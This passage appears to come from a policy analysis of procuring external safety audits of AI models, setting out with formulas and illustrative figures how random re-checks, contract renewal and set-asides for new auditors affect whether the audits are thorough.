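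### Random re-checks

A re-check can be much smaller than a second audit. An expert might read a sample of the logs, repeat some of the attacks, and try a few that a careful auditor would have tried. Suppose this costs €0.2m and always exposes a cursory audit. The chance of discovery is then simply the share of audits that the buyer re-checks. Each audit costs the buyer, on top of the €0.9m for the work,

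s·n·(1 − d)/(d·q) + 0.2q

in millions of euros. The first part is the auditor's profit and the second the average cost of re-checks.

| Share of audits re-checked (illustration, invented figures) | Extra cost per audit, 2 auditors | Extra cost per audit, 6 auditors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €1.13m | €3.35m |
| 25% | €0.49m | €1.38m |
| 50% | €0.32m | €0.77m |
| 75% | €0.30m | €0.59m |
| 100% | €0.31m | €0.53m |

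After subtracting the cost of each, a thorough audit is worth €0.70m more to the buyer than a cursory one. With two auditors competing, the buyer can re-check as few as a quarter of the audits and still gain overall, but with six, re-checking half is not enough. More competition therefore calls for more re-checks, and a government that adds bidders without re-checking more audits may get worse work.

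The Gujarat regulator's experiment re-checked 20% of audits, which worked well for pollution readings. At that rate, two AI auditors would each need a profit of €0.56m. But Gujarat's auditors each audited many plants a year, so a careless one would soon have faced a re-check. A government that buys two AI audits a year and re-checks a fifth of them would carry out one re-check every two and a half years.

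Because specialists are scarce, re-checks are harder to arrange than to pay for. A re-checker must understand the tests, have no stake in the result, and not want the next contract. The government's own institute is the natural candidate, but re-checking takes its staff away from testing models. The buyer can reduce this work by always re-checking new auditors and re-checking proven ones less often, as long as the checks are not so predictable that proven auditors can relax.

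The re-checker also needs access to the same version of the model that the auditor tested. Companies change their models often, so the audit contract should require the company to keep that version available for, say, two months. The buyer should choose which audits to re-check only after the reports have come in, because an auditor that knew beforehand would save its effort for those audits.

### Renewal for good work

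The buyer can also promise to keep hiring an auditor as long as the re-checks go well. This makes the present contract much more valuable to its holder. It no longer has a 1/n chance of next year's work but a near certainty, so n drops out of the formula:

m ≥ s·(1 − d)/(d·q)

With a 50% chance of discovery, the profit needed is €0.11m, regardless of how many rivals are waiting. With six auditors, that is €0.56m less than when they share the work equally. The rivals still matter because they make the buyer's threat to replace an auditor that does badly credible.

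Bidders would compete hard for the first contract, since in the illustration it brings future profit worth €1m. Some might offer to do the first audit at a loss. That need not harm quality, because the winner would still have the future profit to protect, but it favours large firms and well-funded non-profits.

Long appointments also have drawbacks, because an auditor that stays for years may grow close to the company it examines. Older studies of government audits found more substandard work when the auditor had served longer. Rotation limits this problem but makes careful work more expensive to sustain. If the auditor has a one-in-five chance each year of losing the contract for reasons unrelated to its work, and would never get it back, the profit it needs to keep working carefully rises from €0.11m to €0.39m. A buyer can reduce this conflict by moving a good auditor to a different company's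 model instead of ending its work.

The buyer also has to base renewal on evidence of audit quality, such as re-check results and faults that came to light later. If it renews because the reports were punctual and the audited company didn't complain, it rewards the auditors that a company seeking a lenient audit would choose. The audited company should have no vote, although the buyer might ask it about factual errors.

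When only two or three organisations can do the work, the threat not to renew an auditor's contract is weak, because the auditor knows that the buyer has few alternatives and that an AI company may soon offer it other work. The buyer could instead use smaller penalties that it would actually carry out, such as paying less for a poor audit or giving the auditor a smaller share of the next one.

### A share for newcomers

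If the buyer renews every good auditor's contract, newcomers never win a first one, and the pool of auditors shrinks whenever one closes or leaves. A government could reserve one contract in four for an organisation that has not worked for it before. In the two-auditor example, the established firms would then share only three-quarters of the work, and the profit they need would rise from €0.22m to €0.30m per audit.

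That extra €0.08m buys some protection. The buyer can carry out a ban more easily if it has a third auditor who already knows the work, and members of a ring cannot be sure of controlling every tender. A newcomer's mistakes are likely to cost more than the €0.08m. It is less likely to have tested a frontier model before, so the buyer should re-check all of its first audits, at €0.2m each in the illustration.

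The reserved work also has to suit a new firm. The firm could repeat an existing benchmark, or take one specialty within a larger audit, before it leads the search for a dangerous capability. It would need computing power and access to the model on the same terms as the established auditors. The government may have to arrange this, because the AI company has no particular reason to welcome another team.

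Reserving a share of contracts for newcomers does not increase the number of specialists. If the few experts in biological risk leave an established evaluator to found a new one, the buyer has another evaluator to choose from but no more people to do the work. The buyer could require newcomers to train staff as part of the contract, for instance by having a junior researcher work through the audit with an experienced one. This would make the first few audits slower and more expensive, and some of the people trained would go to work for AI companies.
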